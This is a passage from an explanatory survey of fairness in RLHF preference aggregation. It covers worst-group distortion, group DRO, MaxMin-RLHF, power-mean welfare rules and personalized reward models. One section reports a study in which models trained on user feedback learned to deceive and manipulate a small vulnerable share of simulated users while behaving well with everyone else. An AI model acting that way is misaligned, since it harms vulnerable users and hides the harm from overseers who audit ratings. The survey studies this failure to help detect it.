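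Brodkey and colleagues repeated their coffee experiment with generated ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 characters who differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. The researchers combined the ratings into 1,497 simulated people. Average worst-group distortion was 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the policy given people's groups, similar to the coffee results. But choosing an answer at random, the second-best method in the coffee experiment, was the worst here at 1.74. Two of the six answers were factually wrong, and random choice picked one of them a third of the time.

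The contrast with coffee shows that training on everyone's choices can leave the worst-off group better or worse off than no training. It helps when everybody wants to avoid the same bad answers, and can hurt when all the options are acceptable and people have different tastes. Chatbot responses differ both in quality and in how well they suit particular tastes, so neither experiment alone is a good guide to them.

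The sky experiment also had no small groups, since each of the five subgroups was about half the simulated population. Of the five, the half without a technical background had the ratings that least resembled the overall pattern. The technical half must have given the answers more widely spread ratings, because otherwise two halves of equal size would have influenced the overall pattern equally.

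### Three equal groups

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons. Twenty preferred concise responses, twenty detailed ones and twenty a technical, formal style. The researchers trained one simple reward model on the pooled choices and tested it on raters left out of training. Then they sorted the data automatically into three clusters and trained a separate model on each.

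| | One pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| "Majority" group | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" group | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" group | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The three groups in Gopinadh and colleagues' study had the same number of raters, and each rater judged between 15 and 18 prompts, so every group supplied between 31% and 37% of the data. The paper concludes that pooling lets the majority dominate, but its "majority" is just the group that the pooled model happened to serve best. The result therefore can't show how being small affects a group.

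The pooled model's 46.9% accuracy is within the margin of error of the 50% expected from guessing, since the test data included only about 240 comparisons, from a quarter of the raters. The model probably learned almost nothing useful about these raters, whose preferences seem to have largely cancelled out.

The gap of 15.9 points isn't firm evidence either, because each group had only about 80 test comparisons. If the model performed equally well for all three groups, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. The gap of 9.6 points between the separate models is about what chance would produce.

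The rise in overall accuracy from 47% to 68% is much too large to be chance, and it shows that a single model can fail to learn preferences that are easy to learn separately. The researchers programmed the raters to follow their group's preference only 80% to 85% of the time, although they describe the setting as free of noise, so 68% is closer to the best possible result than it looks.

### Are small groups reliably the worst served?

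The coffee results suggest that a group's score depends more on its disagreement with the majority than on its size, and the three simulated groups had different scores even though they were equally large. Being small hurts a group only when its members want something different from the majority, because they then have too few votes to change the result when a developer pools the data.

The average ratings that PRISM participants gave don't fall steadily as groups get smaller. The 117 Black participants gave responses an average score of 70 out of 100, compared with 65 from the 892 White participants. The eight Indigenous participants averaged 71 and the five Hindus 56. However, people use rating scales differently, and five or eight people are too few to represent their groups.

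Small groups turn up at the extremes of an audit, partly because their scores are noisy, but they can be at either end. If an audit reports only the gap between the best and worst scores, readers can't tell which end a small group is at, and they may assume that the smallest group scored worst.

In PRISM, attributes whose groups all have at least 40 members have average gaps of about 4 to 6 points. Accuracy drops by a similar amount on text rewritten in African-American English. These differences are much smaller than the 100-point gap in the grant example.

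A modest gap between demographic groups can hide a complete failure for some of their members. Suppose a reward model is wrong about every choice made by people who depend on financial aid and right about 70% of everyone else's choices. If 20% of one ethnic group and 30% of another depend on aid, the model will correctly predict 56% of the first group's choices and 49% of the second's. An audit by ethnicity would show this 7-point gap but not the model's 0% accuracy for people who depend on aid.

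The PRISM results also don't measure how much people lose, so a 5-point gap could come from disagreements about tone or about information that somebody badly needs. The coffee study comes closer to measuring this, but its stakes are low.

### When the people who are harmed give high ratings

All of these studies depend on badly served people showing it in their choices or ratings. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a case in which they don't. Some developers are interested in training chatbots directly on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up, instead of paid annotators' judgments. A chatbot can get these reactions by being useful, but it can also get them by manipulating some users.

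In one study, researchers trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not how common it is in chatbots people use.

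Breaking down the ratings by group would not expose this harm. Suppose that 80% of ordinary users give a thumbs up and that manipulation raises the figure to 95% among the vulnerable 2%, for an overall approval rate of 80.3%. Even a developer who knew which users were vulnerable would find that they were the most satisfied group and that everyone else had the lowest score. Fitting a separate reward model to the vulnerable users' feedback would make things worse, because that model would learn to reward manipulation even more.

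In the grant example, low-income students chose the answer they needed but were outvoted, so a developer could find the failure by looking at their choices separately. Here the choices are misleading, so the developer has to look for harm in other ways, such as reading conversations or finding out what happened to people afterwards. Reading conversations at random may not be enough. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, a reviewer who reads 30 has a 55% chance of seeing only good behaviour.

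## What happens when training targets the worst-off group?

If developers can tell which choices come from a badly served group, they can give those choices more influence in training. Several methods do this while still producing one policy for everybody.

Suppose 95% of people belong to a large group and 5% to a small one, and each person's score is the share of their needs the policy meets:

| | Large group | Small group | Average |
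|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.865 |
| Policy B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.790 |

The average favours A. The simplest alternative is reweighting, which multiplies the small group's contribution by a fixed number. Moving from A to B raises the small group's score by 0.40 and lowers the large group's by 0.10, so B scores higher overall once the small group has more than 20% of the total weight. At that threshold, each member of the small group counts 4.75 times as much as each member of the large one.

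In preference learning, the developer reweights people's choices rather than their utilities. In the grant example with β = 1, the assistant starts to favour mentioning the grant when low-income students supply 31.6% of the weight instead of 20%, so each of their choices must count about 1.85 times as much as another student's. Ouyang and colleagues considered this kind of extra weight for minority labellers. The extra weight makes the fit noisier because it depends more on a few comparisons. If 500 of 10,000 comparisons come from the small group and the developer raises that group's share of the weight to 20%, an average over the data is only as precise as one from about 6,800 equally weighted comparisons.

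### Weights that follow the loss

With reweighting, somebody has to choose the weight in advance. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa and colleagues developed it for neural networks in 2020. If L_g is the model's average loss on group g, the aim is to

minimize, over all models, the largest L_g.

Minimizing the highest group loss is the same as minimizing Σ_g q_g × L_g, where L_g is the loss for group g, against an opponent who chooses the weights q_g, because the opponent would put all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice, the weights change gradually. After measuring the losses, the algorithm multiplies each q_g by e^(s × L_g), where s is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss.

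Let the weights start at 95% and 5%, with losses of 0.40 for the large group and 0.90 for the small one. With s = 1, the first update gives

0.95 × e^0.40 = 1.417 and 0.05 × e^0.90 = 0.123,

so the small group's weight rises from 5% to 8%. If the losses stayed the same, it would pass one half at the sixth update. Normally the model improves for the small group as the weight rises, and the weights settle when the losses are equal.

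The method needs group labels, unlike the one Hashimoto and colleagues tested on autocomplete users, which focuses on high-error cases. It also needs a model that can't memorize its training data. Otherwise every group's training loss falls to nearly zero and no longer shows which group is worst off, even if the model serves one of them badly on new prompts.

Group robust preference optimization, which Ramesh and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the DPO loss as L_g and needs no separate reward model. The grant example shows what this can achieve. Let d be the amount by which training favours the grant answer, measured as the difference between the two answers' implied scores. If a group chooses that answer with probability p, its loss is

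ln(1 + e^(−d)) + (1 − p) × d.

Only the last term differs between groups, so the two losses are equal only at d = 0. Moving d in either direction raises the larger of the two losses, because well-off students mostly reject the answer that mentions the grant and low-income students nearly always choose it. The best policy by this measure therefore still mentions the grant half the time, as it did at the start. Average utility stays at +0.60, whereas training on pooled data reduced it to about zero. Always mentioning the grant would raise it to +1.20.

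The same tie results whenever the majorities of the two groups prefer different answers, regardless of the groups' sizes or how much each has at stake. DPO's loss measures how well the policy predicts choices, so equalizing it between groups doesn't equalize how much people lose.

A group can also have a high loss because its members choose unreliably. If they pick their preferred answer 60% of the time, their loss can't fall below 0.67, while a group that does so 95% of the time can reach 0.20. Group DRO would keep adding weight to the first group even after the model predicted both as well as possible. Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss from its actual loss would prevent this. Shirali and colleagues cite a version of DPO that minimizes a similar worst-case regret.

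### Raising the lowest group reward

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) brought the worst-group objective to RLHF with reward models, starting from what they call an impossibility result. If 20% of people choose a response 90% of the time and the rest choose it 30% of the time, the pooled rate is 42%, which is 12 points too high for the large group and 48 points too low for the small one. With two groups, the error for a group with weight w is always (1 − w) times the difference between the groups' rates.

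Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem sets a lower limit on how much reward a group loses compared with a policy trained for that group alone. The limit rises as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive. "Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because when groups want different things, no shared policy can match a separate policy for each, including the one they propose.

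The method begins by sorting annotators into a chosen number of clusters, each with its own reward model. Each annotator joins the cluster whose model assigns the highest probability to their recorded choices. The developer then refits the models to their new members and repeats the process until the clusters stop changing. The sorting requires several choices per person. If one model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives 0.5, a set of 20 choices is more than 800 times as probable under the first model, but a single choice is only 1.4 times as probable.

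Policy training then calculates each cluster's average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise the lowest average, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The next update may target a different cluster.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. These preferences were fairly easy to reconcile, because a single review can satisfy both.

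In a larger test, the researchers used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with different preferences. They first trained single reward models on different mixtures of two groups' preferences. The last column of the table averages each model's accuracy on the two groups, weighted by group size.

| Large group to small group | Accuracy, large group | Accuracy, small group | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
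| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

From the first row to the last, accuracy for the second group falls by 28 points while the weighted figure rises slightly. A developer who tested each model on its own mixture of users would see no decline.

The researchers then trained policies from Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 compare their responses with the original model's. On three pairs of preferences, ordinary RLHF with a 10:1 mixture won 45% or 46% of comparisons for the small group, while MaxMin-RLHF won between 56% and 60%. But the MaxMin reward models seem to have been trained on data from equal numbers of annotators in each group, so ordinary RLHF with a 1:1 mixture is the fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, MaxMin-RLHF's win rate was 8 points higher for one group and between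 1 and 3 points higher for the other five. With 50 test prompts, the margin of error on a win rate is about 14 points.

### When the worst-off group is also small

MaxMin-RLHF fits a small group's reward model to that group's data alone, then optimizes the policy against that model whenever the group is worst off. Training can therefore optimize the policy entirely against the reward model with the least data, and the policy can exploit that model's mistakes.

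Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. As the minority's share fell below about 20%, MaxMin-RLHF served that group increasingly badly, and much worse than a policy trained on the true preferences did.

Their remedy assumes that groups have some preferences in common. Each group's reward is a weighted sum of shared traits:

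reward for group g = Σ_k w_gk × trait_k(response).

The model learns the traits from everyone's comparisons and the group's weights from that group's own comparisons. If both groups value correct answers, the model can use the large group's data to learn to recognize correctness for the small group too.

The tests used film reviews and school mathematics problems. In the first, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted positive reviews that were also fairly short. In the second, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. These are the minority's average scores:

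| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Trained on true preferences | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing traits helped on reviews at every minority size, and on mathematics when the minority was 10% or less. With a minority of 15% or 20%, MaxMin-RLHF did better on mathematics, perhaps because the group then had enough data for its own model and the shared traits only constrained it. MaxMin-RLHF's mathematics score was also higher with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%. Extra data shouldn't make a method worse, so the results probably vary a good deal between training runs.

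The researchers built the common preferences into both tests, so a minority whose needs nobody else shares would gain less. The theory also overstates what sharing can do. Mukherjee and colleagues give each group an error bound that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. That bound can't hold for a group that supplies no comparisons, because nothing would determine the group's weights.

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) analysed a similar model for individual annotators and found two sources of error. One shrinks as the pooled data from all annotators grow, while the other shrinks only as the individual annotator supplies more data.

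A method that targets the worst-off group also needs enough data to identify it. Mukherjee and colleagues measure the gap between candidate groups by how spread out each group's ideal policy is. Their estimate of the extra data needed grows with the inverse fourth power of that gap, so halving the gap multiplies the estimate by 16.

### Choosing a system prompt

A developer can apply the same objective without retraining the model. In *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it to choose among 55 system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's question. Their groups are ways of phrasing a question rather than groups of people. They wrote each of 60 medical and 60 financial questions in 24 ways, varying features such as the language and how much the user seemed to know. A language model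 scored the answers for diluted information, completeness and practical usefulness, and lower scores were better.

Without an added system prompt, the worst phrasing scored above the average phrasing for all five chatbots on every measure. The gap was 0.13 to 0.28 points for medical questions and 0.16 to 0.62 for financial ones. Part of the gap is selection noise, because the worst phrasing was picked from 24. But financial questions that suggested low financial literacy got consistently worse answers, by 0.06 to 0.09 points, across the 55 system prompts. This matters because people with low financial literacy are less able to notice what an answer leaves out.

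The researchers chose prompts using 20 questions from each field and tested them on the other 40. One method picked the prompt with the best average, and another picked the one with the best worst-case score across all 72 combinations of phrasing and measure. Their preferred method assigns probabilities to several prompts, minimizes the worst expected score, and allows the average on the 20 questions to be at most 0.5% worse than the best single prompt's. Averaging their test results over five chatbots and two fields gives:

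| How the prompt was chosen | Average score | Worst of 72 scores |
|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Best average | 1.85 | 2.20 |
| Best worst-case score, one prompt | 1.87 | 2.20 |
| Best worst-case score, several prompts | 1.85 | 2.17 |

Almost 90% of the improvement in the worst score came from choosing a prompt that was good on average. Choosing a single prompt for its worst-case score did no better on new questions. Drawing prompts at random from a mixture improved the worst score a little more, with almost no downside, but this advantage holds only on average over the draw, so someone whose question gets an unsuitable prompt still gets a poor answer.

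### Between the average and the minimum

The average and the minimum are two ends of a scale. One way to fill in the middle is the power mean:

M_p = (Σ_g w_g × u_g^p)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p goes to minus infinity the result approaches the minimum. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies by the product of everybody's utilities. Economists call this Nash welfare. For policies A and B the rules give:

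| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, p = 1 | 0.865 | 0.790 | A |
| Nash welfare, p = 0 | 0.835 | 0.789 | A |
| Harmonic mean, p = −1 | 0.766 | 0.787 | B |
| p = −5 | 0.363 | 0.777 | B |
| Minimum | 0.200 | 0.600 | B |

The choice switches at about p = −0.76. Nash welfare, often presented as a compromise between total welfare and equality, still leaves the small group at 0.20 here, because 5% of the people have only 5% of the influence on the product. If each group counted once instead of each person, the scores would be 0.42 and 0.69, and Nash welfare would select B. Group size has no effect on the minimum.

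Park and colleagues use a different family, which also works when rewards are negative:

(1/α) × ln(average of e^(α × reward)).

Setting α = 0 gives the average, and very negative values approach the minimum. The choice between the two policies switches at about α = −3.3. Park and colleagues show that their rules satisfy six standard axioms from social choice theory, but the axioms don't determine α, so someone still has to decide how much the large group should give up for the small one.

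### When the minimum asks too much

Suppose a policy C gives everyone 0.61. Maximizing the minimum favors C over B, so 95% of people lose 0.19 each so that the other 5% can gain 0.01 each. In total, the large group loses 361 times as much as the small group gains. A power mean would rank C above B only if p were below about −181. Many people who accept the move from A to B would reject the move from B to C, including people who think the worst-off should come first.

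The objective also depends on which group is measured as worst off, and small groups often have the lowest measured score by chance. The developer may then make the model worse for everyone else to fix a problem that doesn't exist. Training on this objective gives people a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction, because a group that reports lower scores gets more influence. Park and colleagues propose attaching a cost to feedback, designed so that each annotator does best by reporting honestly.

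Even if the scores are accurate, the developer has to average each group's rewards across questions before taking the minimum. Suppose one policy scores 1 for the first group and 0 for the second on one question, and the reverse on another. Both groups average 0.5. A second policy scores 0.3 for both groups on both questions. If training takes the lowest group reward on each question, the first policy gets 0 and the second gets 0.3, so training favours the second policy even though its worst-group average is 0.3 rather than 0.5.

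Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, applied the minimum question by question. They trained a small model to predict how people in different countries would rank the answers to survey questions. In one comparison, the worst-served country's score for exactly matching rankings was 0.28 with the minimum and 0.31 with an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far. The difference is small, and on other measures the minimum sometimes did better.

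### What comparisons leave open

A deeper objection is that even unlimited comparisons leave an unknown constant in each group's utility scores, because choices depend only on differences in utility.

In the grant example, the answer without the grant is worth 0 to everybody, and the answer with it is worth −1 to well-off students and +10 to low-income students. The lowest group utility is 0 without the grant and −1 with it, so the minimum rule leaves the grant out. Suppose well-off students' utilities were all 5 higher, perhaps because they have other sources of advice and are better off whatever the assistant says. Their choices wouldn't change, but the lowest utility would be 4 with the grant and still 0 without it, so the same rule would include the grant.

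The average doesn't have this problem. The extra 5 raises it by 4 for both answers, and mentioning the grant remains better by 1.2.

Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted averages have this property. They consider any rule that combines the groups' utilities for a response into one number, and require it to rank responses the same way whatever constants we add. If the range of possible utilities is wide enough, the difference between two responses' combined scores can then depend only on how much each group's utility changes between them. It follows that the effects of two successive changes must add up:

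effect(a + b) = effect(a) + effect(b).

Apart from some pathological functions, only weighted sums satisfy this equation. The theorem rules out the minimum, Nash welfare, and the intermediate rules in the table. It allows reweighting, because a sum with any fixed weights satisfies the equation. But Shirali and colleagues argue that counting people unequally needs a strong justification.

This theorem is about what comparison data can determine, not what is fair. Someone who believes the worst-off group should come first can accept the theorem and conclude that the developer needs better data. Weighted averages also need a common unit for the groups' utilities, which choices alone don't provide.

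The theorem covers only rules that score each response without comparing it to any other. A rule can avoid the unknown constants by measuring each group's gain from a starting point, for example by maximizing the smallest gain over the reference policy. In the grant example, the reference policy mentions the grant half the time, and any change makes one group worse off, so the rule keeps the reference policy. Any group can therefore block a change, including the well-off students who merely find the information tedious.

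Park and colleagues mention another option, Nash bargaining, which multiplies together each person's gain over the response that is worst for them. If the assistant mentions the grant with probability x, a well-off student gains 1 − x and a low-income student gains 10x. With 80% of students well-off and 20% low-income, the product is largest when (1 − x)^0.8 × x^0.2 is largest, which happens at x = 0.2. The 10 doesn't affect this result, because multiplying one group's utilities by any positive number multiplies the product for every policy by the same factor. The rule therefore needs no common unit of utility, but it also doesn't count how much the grant matters to the students who need it.

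A developer who wants to protect a group because it has a lot to lose therefore needs a measure that means the same for everyone, such as the share of needs met in policies A and B. The developer can then set a minimum score for each group and maximize the average among the policies that meet it. If every group must score at least 0.50, using B three-quarters of the time and A the rest meets the minimum exactly, with an average of 0.809. Policy C also meets it but averages only 0.61, so the developer would choose the mix of A and B, and the large group wouldn't have to give up 0.19 for a gain of 0.01.

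A standard can be impossible to meet, as 0.60 would be for the Somali writers in the earlier example, whose best achievable score was 0.55. A standard also gives the developer no reason to improve service to a group that already meets it. But it doesn't require comparing one student's satisfaction with another's. For example, the developer of the admissions assistant could require that at least 95% of answers about paying for college mention every major grant the student may qualify for, and check this by reading the answers.

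## Does giving different groups different answers solve the problem?

A policy that treats all users alike can't serve every group well when groups want opposite things. Brodkey and colleagues give the simplest case, with two responses. Half of users get a utility of 1 from the first and 0 from the second, and the other half get the reverse. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of 0.5. A policy that chooses responses based on each user's type can give everyone 1.

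If the second type makes up 5% of users, the best single policy already earns an average reward of 0.95. Separate answers raise that average by only 0.05, even though they raise the second type's reward from 0 to 1. A developer who looked only at the average might decide that separate answers weren't worth the effort.

When groups don't overlap, the developer can train a separate policy for each. But a student can be a veteran, a transfer applicant and a parent at once, and can receive only one answer. Training a policy for every combination of groups would leave very little data for each one.

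### One specialist per group

Brodkey and colleagues propose groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF) as a solution for one prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. Each group has a specialist, which is a set of probabilities for giving each response, and each specialist has a weight. Someone in one group gets that specialist's probabilities, and someone in several groups gets a weighted average of their specialists' probabilities.

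Training uses one comparison per person. The algorithm draws one response from the policy it would currently use for that person and another at random from the remaining responses, and the person picks one. It then updates only the specialists for that person's groups. Each of these specialists becomes more likely to give the chosen response, and gains weight if it already favoured that response more than the average did. The final policy averages the policies from all the rounds.

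Suppose a student is both a veteran and a transfer applicant. The veterans' specialist mentions veterans' education benefits 80% of the time and the transfer specialist 20% of the time. The two have equal weight, so the student has a 50% chance of getting an answer that mentions the benefits. If the student picks an answer that mentions them over one that doesn't, an update with a step size of 0.5 raises the specialists' rates to 87% and 29%. It also raises the veterans' specialist's weight from 50% to 57.5%. The next student in both groups then has a 62% chance of hearing about the benefits.

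### What the guarantee covers

With enough data, no fixed policy can win noticeably more than half the choices against GLHF's policy within any named group. This holds for all the groups at once. If people also follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same β, each group's distortion stays below the limit that Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole. At β = 5 that limit is 2.53, so every group gets at least about 40% of the average utility that its own best single policy would give it.

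Forty per cent is not much, but the guarantee has to cover groups whose members have nothing in common except the label. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can promise more in that case. They also prove a better bound for groups that mostly agree. Apart from sampling error, the utility a group loses is at most

(worst-case limit − 1) × disagreement,

where disagreement is the average utility members would get from their own favourite responses, minus the average they would get from the group's best single policy. If all members share a favourite and the policy may move far enough from the reference policy to give it every time, the loss is zero.

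Whether giving groups different answers solves the problem therefore depends on how the developer chooses the groups. In the version of the grant example with utilities from 0 to 1 and β = 10, grouping students by income works because low-income students all want the answer with the grant. Suppose the developer groups students by home state instead, and 20% of the students in each state are low-income. Each state then has the same mix of preferences as the whole population, so GLHF leaves the grant out in every state, just as Nash learning does.

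The developer must also name the groups before training and know who belongs to them, both in training and in use.

### What a small group costs

The error in the guarantee is roughly

8 × √(C / (T × p)),

where T is the number of people who each supply one comparison and p is the group's share of them. C depends mainly on the number of responses, the number of groups and the confidence level. It also grows with T, but so slowly that this hardly matters. Since T × p is the number of comparisons from the group, a 1% group needs a hundred times as much total data as the whole population for the same error bound. With the same total data, its error bound is at least ten times as large.

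With four responses, six groups and 95% confidence, the full formula requires about 190,000 comparisons to guarantee that no fixed alternative wins more than 55% of choices over the whole population. The same guarantee for a group making up 1% of the population requires about 20 million. Both figures are for a single prompt.

These figures far overstate the data needed in practice. In the coffee study, GLHF had the lowest worst-group distortion of the methods tested after only about 3,000 comparisons. But the factor of a hundred reflects a real constraint rather than a loose bound, because any method that learns about a group only from its own members needs enough of them. A developer who recruits members directly can avoid collecting most of the extra data. Adding groups increases the data requirement much less. Naming 1,000 groups instead of ten less than doubles the data needed for a group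 of a given size.

### Inferring a person's type

Other methods try to infer a person's preferences from their choices, without a group label. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train two networks together. An encoder turns a few of a person's comparisons into a short list of numbers, with some uncertainty attached, and a reward model uses that list to score responses. Training rewards accurate predictions of the person's other choices and penalizes lists that are far from a standard distribution.

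One test simulated two types of user, one that valued helpfulness and one that valued honesty. Given two to eight of a user's answers, the method predicted that user's choices with 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for a single reward model. With four types, the figures were 61% and 53%. The researchers had removed the comparisons on which all users agreed, which makes the advantage look larger than it would be on ordinary data. The method still beat the single model when they flipped a quarter of a user's answers, but not when they flipped half, because the answers then contained no information about the user. The reported accuracies are averages, so they don't show how accurate the method was for users with rare preferences.

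A system that infers each user's group from their answers will probably misclassify members of a small group more often. Suppose 95% of users are type A and 5% are type B, and each user answers five questions on which the types disagree, picking their own type's answer 80% of the time. Each type B answer multiplies the odds that the user is type B by four. But those odds start at 1 to 19, so type B becomes the better guess only if the user gives at least four type B answers. The best guess is then wrong for 26% of type B users and 0.7% of type A users, although it is right for 98% of users overall.

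Treating the two types as equally common would reduce the error rate for type B to 6%, but it would also raise the rate for type A to 6%. Type A users wrongly labelled B would then outnumber the actual type B users.

However, an assistant can weigh how much each group stands to gain or lose instead of acting on its best guess about the user. In the original grant example, mentioning the grant makes a well-off student worse off by 1 and a low-income student better off by 10, so it is worth doing whenever the chance that the student is low-income exceeds one in eleven. This rule protects low-income students whom the model can't identify with confidence. But the assistant needs to know that the grant is worth 10 to them, and pairwise choices mostly don't record how much someone prefers one answer to another.

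In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) use several reward models and a router, a small network that sets each model's weight for a given prompt. They first train the reward models and router on anonymous comparisons, then adjust the router using 50 examples for each quality a user might ask for, such as clarity or humour. On one dataset with nine such qualities, average accuracy rose from 66% with a single reward model to 82%. Accuracy on clarity rose from 47% to 92%, but it fell from 68% to 63% on creativity and from 84% to 75% on storytelling. These are qualities rather than groups of people, but someone who mainly wanted stories would have been better off with the single model.

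The average gain also depends on the training data. When Shen and colleagues trained both systems on a much larger public dataset, the single model scored 80% on the same test and MiCRo scored 81%. They also prove that a single model must make some error when groups differ, but their lower bound on that error is proportional to the smallest group's share, so it is close to zero when that group is tiny.

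### People unlike anyone in the training data

A person's tastes may also be absent from the training data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, that takes a person's earlier choices as input and predicts their next one without retraining. In a simulation, GPT-2, a small language model, was 92.5% accurate for people with tastes like those in training, but only 69.4% accurate for people with different tastes. Adding response times changed these figures to 90.5% and 87.5%.

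They then tested the method on 42 real people choosing between pairs of foods. Given 16 earlier choices, accuracy for people unlike those in training was 63% without response times and 71% with them. But the method averages choices and response times over several people with the same tastes, and there may not be several people who share very unusual tastes.

Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer cannot adapt to new people from their choices alone if it can apply only a fixed linear formula to a summary of those choices and the true relation is curved. This does not establish their broader conclusion that such adaptation is fundamentally impossible. If a person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the compared responses are varied enough, different tastes still produce different summaries. A more flexible model could in principle tell those tastes apart, given enough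 choices.

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies what the training population must contain. In Kang's model, responses share a set of features that each person weights differently. Kang proves that a simple learning method can keep its total loss from mistakes limited, provided that users' tastes together cover every feature that could change somebody's best answer. Otherwise, the loss keeps growing, though slowly. For instance, if none of the training users cared about financial aid, their choices would reveal little about which answers on that subject are good. Including a few users who do care formally satisfies the condition, but the measure of diversity counts them in proportion to their share, so learning from them can still be slow.

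Kang also notes that the evidence for personalization is mixed, since some studies find that a single model predicts preferences at least as well as personalized ones.

### Do people with rare preferences benefit?

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PAFO* with two datasets of simulated users. The first, Personal-LLM, had 100 users whose tastes were mixtures of ten public reward models. The researchers defined the minority as the 15 users whose choices the others agreed with least. The second, DSP, had 500 users who each liked one of five writing styles. Three of the styles each had 5% of the users, and those users formed the minority.

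PAFO, the researchers' own method, starts with a personalized reward model trained on everyone's choices. Its input includes a learned code for each user and some of that user's past choices. The researchers train copies of this model further on the minority groups' choices to produce specialists. They then train one final model to reproduce the score differences given by whichever model suits each person's group. The final model needs group labels during training but not afterwards.

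| Accuracy | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, others | DSP, minority | DSP, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Group preference optimization | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Personalized model with user codes | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| The same, with extra weight on the minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
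| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| Minority specialists alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |

On Personal-LLM, two personalized methods predicted the minority's choices less accurately than the single model did. Accuracy fell 6 points with variational preference learning, which could be chance because the minority's test set had only 300 comparisons. It fell 23 points with group preference optimization, which predicts a person's choices from a few examples, and that drop is too large to be chance. On DSP, both methods got about two thirds of the minority's choices wrong, much like the single model. Personalization therefore doesn't always help the people who most need it, although the version with user codes helped them a lot.

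PAFO's lead over simple reweighting is less impressive. On Personal-LLM it is five comparisons out of 300, and the researchers tried only mild reweighting, counting each minority comparison between 1.1 and 1.3 times as much as the others. PAFO has a clearer advantage on DSP, where reweighting lowered results for the other users by 2 points and PAFO barely lowered them.

The last row shows that if the developer knew each user's group, the minority could use its own specialists and get 87% accuracy on Personal-LLM, instead of the 75% it gets from the final model, which works without group labels. PAFO had an easier task than it would in a real service, because every test user had already supplied 20 comparisons in training and had a learned code. Zhao and colleagues didn't test it on new users, and they assume that people's preferences stay the same.

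Overall accuracy would have hidden much of this. On DSP, PAFO was 43 points more accurate than the single model for the minority, but only 6 points more accurate overall. Group preference optimization and the single model were within 3 points of each other in overall accuracy on both datasets, even though their accuracy for the minority differed by 23 points on one of them. A developer who compares personalized systems by average accuracy can therefore choose one that fails the minority, as can also happen with a single policy.

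### When labels are missing or wrong

People who use a service without an account, or who decline to answer questions about themselves, have no group label. GLHF can include everyone in a universal group and give these unlabeled users that group's policy. The unlabeled users then get roughly the answers Nash learning would give the whole population, and those answers leave out the grant.

Wrong labels can undo the benefit even for people who do provide information. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of 1,000 people and 10% of the labels in both groups are wrong. Then 45 of the 50 minority members are labelled as minority, but so are 95 majority members, who make up more than two thirds of the people with that label. If the two groups want opposite answers and have the same amount at stake, as in the two-type case, the "minority" specialist will learn to give the majority's answer.

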